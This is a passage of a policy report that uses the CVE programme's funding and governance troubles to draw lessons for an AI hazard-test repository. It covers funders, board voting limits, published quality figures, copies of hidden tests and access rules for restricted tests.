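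After the funding scare, some Board members set up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit charity that wanted to run CVE with CISA as one of several contributors. In September 2025 the Foundation described its goals as compatible with CISA's and offered to work with the agency. As of July 2026 it had not taken over, and CISA was still paying MITRE to operate the programme. A charity could accept money from many countries, but its most willing donors might be the companies whose product flaws it numbers.

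The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a "Global Vulnerability Catalog", which governments, philanthropies and industry would fund. It would only issue vulnerability numbers and maintain the shared records. Each country or region could build its own services on top, as the EU has already done with its vulnerability database, which uses CVE numbers. The catalog is still a proposal, but in March 2026 EU officials were considering a more formal role in supporting CVE.

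GCVE, the European project whose copies of CVE records appear in earlier examples, is already more decentralised. Participating organisations can issue their own identifiers without going through a central body. This removes one point of failure but makes duplicates more likely. Duplicates occur even within a single programme, as when the libwebp flaw got two CVE numbers.

Beardsley worries that putting CVE explicitly under the US government could encourage other countries to build rival systems, though he notes that they cooperate happily with NASA. The arrangement that nearly failed in 2025 is still largely in place, but more people are planning for what might replace it.

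### CISA's plan for a "Quality Era"

In September 2026 CISA published a paper on how to improve CVE now that AI tools are finding so many more flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, lists its four dimensions of quality and some of the measures it suggests:

| Dimension | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Governance | How quickly the programme makes decisions and resolves conflicts of interest |
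| Participation | The number and diversity of active numbering authorities |
| Data infrastructure | How reliably the system stays online and responds to requests |
| Record content | The share of records that meet set criteria, and how often they need correcting |

The paper sets no targets or deadlines for any of these.

Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers for commercial software, told Starks that the paper does nothing about CVE's most important problem, the large and growing share of new records without a machine-readable software identifier. Alrich's work gives him a reason to stress this gap, but NVD's backlog makes it more serious because fewer records now get a product name later.

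Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said the programme could already measure many of the things in the paper but doesn't publish the results. Without these baseline figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the "Quality Era" improves anything.

A test repository would have the same problem if it began publishing audits only after promising to improve. It would also need large enough samples. If it audits 200 random tests each year and finds 88% sound in the first year and 92% in the second, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Editors should therefore publish the sample size with the figure and avoid announcing an improvement that may be due to chance.

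### How AI collections pay for their work

Inspect Evals is much smaller than CVE but has had similar funding trouble. Arcadia Impact, which manages it, has worked under contract to the UK's AI Security Institute since January 2025. Later that year, Arcadia Impact asked for funding to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the staff to 1.2 instead.

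The maintainers estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to answer most bug reports and code submissions within the times they had promised. They expected to have less than 45. Researchers at the British and American governments' AI institutes were using the collection, some of them to test models before release, so slow repairs could affect important work.

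Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to cover September to November 2025, and donors on the funding site Manifund provided it. Arcadia put the total budget for those three months at £90,000, of which the British institute's contract supplied £53,000, or 59%. The collection therefore still depended mainly on one contract, and it had funding for only three months. Two of the donors said that a larger funder should take over.

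Staff can have conflicts of interest too. One of the engineers in the funding request was also an Anthropic contractor. There is no sign that this affected any evaluation, and it would be hard to hire only people who have never worked for a developer. But maintainers should disclose such work, and the rule against deciding disputes about an employer's models should also cover contractors.

The people behind the AI Incident Database hoped to share its work among many organisations. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), writes that after eight years this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He blames the law more than a lack of interest, because a company that writes down how its AI harmed someone may have to hand over that document in a lawsuit. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, since they are used to collecting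 reports of security flaws and data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is politically harder to collect, and he ends the article with an appeal for donations.

Sharing a hazard test is less risky for a company than sharing a report of real harm, because a test can exist without anyone having been hurt. But a victim's lawyer might still use a record showing that a developer knew its assistant failed the insulin test, so the repository's operators shouldn't assume that companies will volunteer their most revealing tests. If governments find security tests easier to fund than tests of medical advice, the repository will need other funding for the medical tests, or its coverage will follow its funders' interests.

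### Choices for a hazard test repository

CVE's history supports some of the choices below more strongly than others.

| Choice | What CVE's record shows | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | Dependence on one contract put the whole programme at risk | Several funders would be steadier |
| Limits on developers' votes | Companies with an interest in the rules hold many Board seats | A limit would lead to fairer decisions |
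| Public minutes | A Board can publish them regularly | Publication would discourage bad decisions |
| Notice before rule changes | CVE requires notice but sets no minimum | Sixty days would usually be enough |
| No retroactive rule changes | CVE forbids them | The same rule suits test admission |
| Published quality figures | Critics can't judge progress without them | Publishing them would improve the tests |
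| Copies held elsewhere | Other databases already carry CVE records | Hidden tests can also have safe copies |
| A named body for restricted tests | Nothing, because CVE records are public | The whole design |

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A repository with one funder has a 41% chance of losing all its money within five years. With four equal funders who decide independently, the chance of losing half or more of the budget in a given year is about 5%, but the chance of losing at least one funder is 34%. Having several funders therefore makes large losses less likely but smaller cuts more likely, so the repository should keep a reserve. Funders' decisions won't be fully independent, though. If most of the money came from AI companies, one bad year for the industry could cause several of them to leave together.

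The board should include some AI developers because they know a lot about testing, but too few to block a rule change by themselves. On a board of nine where rule changes need six votes, the most it can include is three, since four could block a change that everyone else supports. Low attendance could undo this limit, because three developers would make up half of a meeting of six. The board should count votes as a share of all nine seats, and treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one developer.

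**Rule changes.** A new rule about which tests to admit should apply from the next release and not retroactively, but maintainers should still be able to correct grader errors in old results. The board should publish its reasons for each new rule and the comments it received, which would give readers more information than CVE's brief summaries of discussions.

**Copies.** Several universities or libraries could hold copies of the public tests. Hidden tests need more care, so the repository could give an encrypted copy to each of three independent organisations and split the key so that opening it takes any two of them. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, at least two will be available 97% of the time. The agreement should also name an organisation that can take over numbering new tests, since the copies only preserve old ones.

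A small access committee, separate from the fundraisers, should decide who may see restricted tests, such as the biological-weapons questions. It should include specialists who understand the danger and at least one member who can speak for outside evaluators, but no one employed by a developer. It should record the reason for each decision and allow one appeal. Funders should have to apply like everyone else, so that an AI company can't get an early look at hidden tests by donating.
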